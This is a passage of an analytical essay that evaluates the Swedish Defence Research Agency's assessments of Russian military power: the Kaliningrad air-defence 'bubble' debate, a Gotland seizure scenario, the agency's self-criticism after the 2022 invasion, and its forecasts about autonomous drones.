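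FOI has been more reliable on what particular Russian weapons can do than on how well Russian forces would fight. Its forecast about autonomous drones was right about the direction, but the scale is harder to confirm. Readers can also infer two possible weaknesses from how FOI works: it depends on government clients and on public sources.

### Published criticism: *Bursting the Bubble*

Military writers use "anti-access/area denial", or A2/AD, for weapons that keep an enemy out of a region. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, many Western maps showed a circle around Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, with a radius of 400 kilometres, the advertised range of Russia's S-400 air-defence system. The fear was that Russia could seize a Baltic country and then use Russian missiles to stop help from arriving.

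In *Bursting the Bubble* (March 2019), FOI's Robert Dalsjö, Christofer Berglund and Michael Jonsson argued that these circles were misleading. They thought the myth was itself harmful. In a summary that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reprinted as *Moscow's missile capabilities in Baltics not nearly as dangerous as they seem*, they warned that NATO's promise of collective defence would come into question if the alliance seemed unable to protect its Baltic members.

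Dalsjö explained the technical argument in an interview, Defense & Aerospace Report's *Swedish Defence Research Agency's Dalsjö on Realities vs Hype About Russia's Military* (2019). The S-400's 400-kilometre missile was not yet in service, and the one Russia used reached 200–250 kilometres. That missile needs a ground radar to follow the target throughout the engagement, and the earth's curvature hides a low-flying aircraft from the radar until it is close. FOI's specialists put the S-400's effective range against small, manoeuvring targets at very low altitude at about 20 kilometres.

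The horizon also limits the Bastion-P anti-ship missile, whose own radar can find ships only about 40 kilometres away. The Iskander ballistic missile does not have this limit, but Dalsjö counted only 24 ready missiles in Kaliningrad, with 24 reloads. He considered cruise missiles the greater threat to targets on land.

Meta-Defense's *What is the Russian anti-aircraft and anti-missile system S-400 really worth?* (2019) accepted most of these facts but rejected FOI's conclusion. (The French site also mistook FOI for Sweden's military intelligence agency.) The article argued that Russia never meant the S-400 to work alone. The S-400 forces attacking aircraft to fly low, where they burn more fuel and come within reach of shorter-range systems such as Buk and Tor. It also keeps tankers and radar aircraft at a distance. FOI had granted that the S-400 threatened large aircraft, so the two disagreed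 mainly about whether to judge the system by itself.

In *Is Russia's S-400 a Paper Tiger or a Real Air Force Killer?* (The National Interest), Charlie Gao praised FOI's analysis but thought it sold the S-400 "a little too short". FOI doubted that Russia could soon learn to guide the missiles with data from radar aircraft. Gao pointed out that Soviet MiG-31 fighters could already pass target data to one another, though he admitted that sending it to a ground system might be much harder. He also thought FOI had underestimated how many weapons it would take to knock out an S-400 radar. FOI had dismissed the Pantsir, a short-range system that protects the S-400, partly because Israel had destroyed several in Syria. Gao replied that those had operated without help from the S-400's stronger radar.

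Michael Kofman (2019), an American specialist on the Russian military, raised a broader objection in *It's Time to Talk About A2/AD*. He called FOI's report a welcome correction to the hype but said it was still a tactical discussion about how long Russia's "sticks" were. In his view, Russia expected American aircraft to get through and planned to wear them down while striking airfields, command posts and supply lines, rather than sit behind a defensive bubble. Adamsky (2021), in *Moscow's Aerospace Theory of Victory*, a paper for CNA, likewise calls A2/AD a misnomer for Russian thinking.

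In a January 2020 post, which the Norwegian site Stratagem republished as *Russian A2/AD misunderstood*, Kofman complained that some colleagues had become too dismissive. He did not name FOI, but one of his arguments bears on its 20-kilometre figure. Russia often puts its radars on masts 24 or 40 metres high. He calculated that these could detect an aircraft flying at 100 metres from 62 or 67 kilometres away, compared with 27 kilometres for a radar at a height of 5 metres.

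A common approximation for the radar horizon is

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the aircraft in metres. This roughly matches Kofman's figures for the masts but gives about 50 kilometres for the low radar, so a mast helps less than he thought. If the aircraft flies at 10 metres, the formula gives 22 kilometres for the low radar and 33 for the 24-metre mast. FOI's figure is therefore plausible for a pilot who can stay extremely low. Kofman doubted that many Western pilots had trained to do that.

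FOI followed its report with a conference in Stockholm in December 2019 and published the proceedings in June 2020 as *Beyond Bursting Bubbles*, which covered a wider range of threats and included some outside views. Häggblom, an independent Finnish analyst, contributed a chapter on the different ways countries protect themselves against long-range missiles, which he describes in *Contributed chapter to FOI report Beyond Bursting Bubbles* (2020). He had already replied to Kofman on his blog in *Russian A2/AD overrated, underrated and poorly understood* (2020), where he guessed that the S-400 was overrated and that Buk and Tor were underrated, because they are easier to hide. This seems a better summary of the dispute than either "bubble" or "burst bubble".

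The war in Ukraine has tested only part of FOI's analysis, because Ukraine could not attack Russian air defences the way NATO would. According to an FOI memo cited by Wavell Room (2023), a British military site, Ukraine had about 80 combat aircraft at the start of the invasion, against more than 300 Russian ones in the region.

Russia lost many of its air-defence systems in the first months of the war in Ukraine, some of them to fairly simple drones. The Pantsir did not do particularly well, and Ukraine captured at least three that their crews had abandoned. These losses support FOI's analysis. But Ukraine's own ground-based defences survived partly by moving around and firing in short ambushes, and they helped stop a much larger air force from controlling the sky. That supports the critics' point that mobile, layered defences are hard to destroy. Russian pilots were poor at attacking air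 defences, though, so NATO might have an easier time destroying them.

*Bursting the Bubble* also warned that Russia might seize the Swedish island of Gotland in a crisis and put air defences there. Suzanne Freeman tested this idea in *Are Current Russian Expeditionary Capabilities Capable of a Coup de Main* (2021), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. She assumed that Russia would need twice as many troops as Sweden. Russia had up to 1,800 suitable naval infantry in Kaliningrad, and Sweden had about 850 soldiers on the island.

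Russia would need close to ten hours of helicopter flights to land all the troops, and Sweden could bring in 1,200 marines in about nine hours. Flying in enough paratroopers from the Moscow area would take four and a half days. Freeman concluded that the operation was possible but much harder than it looked. Her test was only partly independent because she took several figures from FOI, including the number of Russian units ready at short notice.

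### Criticism from inside FOI: Russian strength before 2022

FOI had been more impressed by the Russian forces as a whole. When it released the 2019 edition of its ten-year study, it announced that Russia had made substantial progress towards an efficient fighting force. Fredrik Westerlund, one of the editors, said that Russia had closed the gap between its ambitions and its military capability. FOI expected Russia to improve more slowly and consolidate its gains, notably the ability to launch a regional war.

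The sharpest criticism of this view came from FOI's own staff, about ten weeks into the invasion. In *A Brutal Examination*, published in the journal *Survival*, Dalsjö, Jonsson and Norberg (2022) wrote that earlier assessments, including their own, had "clearly missed the mark" on some important measures. Their examples included the 2019 study and a 2021 FOI report on Western forces in northern Europe.

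Dalsjö and colleagues also reviewed how FOI, RAND and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London had analysed a short war between Russia and NATO. All three expected Russia to win at least the first phase in northern Europe. Dalsjö and colleagues thought this might still be true, since seizing a small area is easier than occupying Ukraine. But they no longer trusted several of the assumptions behind it: that Russia could contest control of the air over the Baltic states, that its armoured units would be hard to stop, and that a Russian battle group was equal to a NATO one.

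Most of the mistakes concerned things that are hard to count. Russian units ran short of food and fuel, used insecure radios or mobile phones, and failed to coordinate ground and air attacks. The "battalion tactical group", which some Western analysts had taken for a clever innovation, may just have been the most a peacetime brigade could field.

Dalsjö and colleagues offered three explanations: wishful thinking in the Kremlin, too much faith in new ideas about warfare, and corruption that years of reform had only covered up. They thought none was enough alone. The first is the least damaging to FOI's analysis, because a capable army can fail under a bad political plan. If corruption was the main cause, analysts had misjudged the army itself.

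One lesson concerns Russia's large annual exercises. More than ten years of them should have made Russian forces good at fighting together, but in Ukraine they did not fight the way they had trained. Norberg, who had written FOI's book on those exercises, was therefore helping to reassess the value of his own evidence.

FOI got some things right in 2019. It expected Russia to keep using force to support its ambitions, and warned that clear signs of an imminent conflict would be hard to obtain. The 2022 article also gave good advice in cautioning against swinging from overestimation to "an equally gross underestimation". Kofman's *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* (2024) found that Russian forces had become more flexible and effective in defence, though they still made costly counterattacks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) described a force that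 by October 2025 had reorganised for positional war but probably could not manoeuvre effectively on a large scale. FOI's 2026 study of Russian military thinking describes much the same stalemate.

A separate Swedish mistake should not be counted against FOI. *Swedish intelligence, Russia and the war in Ukraine* (Jonsson, 2024) discusses reports that Swedish intelligence did not expect a full-scale invasion, partly because it thought Russia had gathered too few troops to subdue Ukraine. The troop assessment was closer to the truth than most published estimates, but it led to the wrong conclusion about what Putin would do.

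### FOI's technology claims against later evidence

FOI forecast that autonomous targeting would be used more widely from the autumn of 2025, but added that human operators would still decide whether to strike. According to Nordic Defence Sector, FOI took the point about human operators from official statements.

The best later evidence on Russia is Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS report published in April 2026. She concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found computers powerful enough to run AI software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. The drones also chose targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups.

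This supports FOI's forecast about the direction of development but leaves the scale uncertain, because Bondar's summary of her findings gives no number of V2Us and her subject is Russia, not Ukraine. The V2U also casts doubt on the assurance about human operators, because nobody can approve the drone's choice of target in flight if it has no link to an operator. FOI attributed that assurance to officials, but in this case their statements did not reliably indicate what Russia would do.

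Engvall's work on Russian military research has held up unevenly. His primer's view of combat as a stage in developing new technology looks even stronger now, because FOI's drone report describes the path from design to use as taking only weeks. His concern about Russian electronics also holds up, since Russia still depends on foreign parts, but sanctions have not cut off the supply. Of the 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems that Bondar examined, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States.

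The war has challenged Engvall's picture of a rigid system in which little gets made without a state order. Bondar finds that civilian engineers and volunteers often build the first version of a drone, and the state pays for mass production once the drone has worked at the front. She also finds that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that serve both civilian and military customers. Engvall's account may have been accurate in 2021, but it leaves out what is now an important source of Russian innovation.

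*High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, Zysk's 2023 study, takes a position between the two. Zysk agreed with Engvall about Russia's ambition but was very unsure whether the country could adopt military AI widely in the short or medium term. She distinguished automation, with which Russia had long experience, from machine learning, in which it was less advanced. Corruption, bureaucracy, the loss of skilled people and restricted access to foreign technology were all obstacles. Still, she thought dismissing Russia's plans would be a mistake.

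Bondar's findings fit this caution fairly well. Russia has not caught up in advanced AI research, but its developers adapt open models from the West and China and put narrow AI functions into cheap drones. Although Engvall could document funding and official priorities, a reader could not have predicted from them which of these efforts would reach the front.

### Inferred objections: independence and open sources

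Nobody cited here has accused FOI of distorting its findings to suit a client, but no search on the question was completed. This is a concern because FOI's clients are usually the ministry or the Armed Forces. A client can influence research without changing the conclusions, for instance by not requesting studies of awkward questions.

FOI's legal duty to observe integrity is some evidence of its independence, but its publications are better evidence. *Bursting the Bubble* played down a threat that a defence ministry might have used to ask for more money, and the *Survival* article publicly admitted mistakes. None of this is proof, and Sweden also had an interest in showing that NATO could reach the Baltic states, so the 2019 report was not obviously inconvenient for its government.

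The same objection applies to American research, depending on who paid for each study. US European Command funded Freeman's paper on Gotland, and CNA's report on Russian AI also had a military client. The objection is weaker for RAND's study of the PLA, which had no government client.

Open sources give a skewed picture because governments publish their plans and hide their failures. Before 2022, Russia held large exercises and displayed impressive new weapons, while officers sent false reports even to their own superiors. Foreign analysts had little chance of seeing through this from published material. The problem is as serious for CNA, CSET and RAND as for FOI. Bondar also used only unclassified material, and Zysk notes that many of Russia's documents on AI remain secret.

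Secret sources aren't a complete remedy, however. Swedish intelligence had them and reportedly misread Russia's intentions, and Jonsson cites a press report that the CIA had expected Putin to conquer Ukraine quickly. Open sources can also reveal real limits when analysts can check them against something firm, as *Bursting the Bubble* did with the curvature of the earth. This is harder for AI, because a parade or a procurement notice shows almost nothing about how well software works. The most convincing evidence about the V2U came from taking captured drones apart, and Russian strategy papers could not have supplied it.
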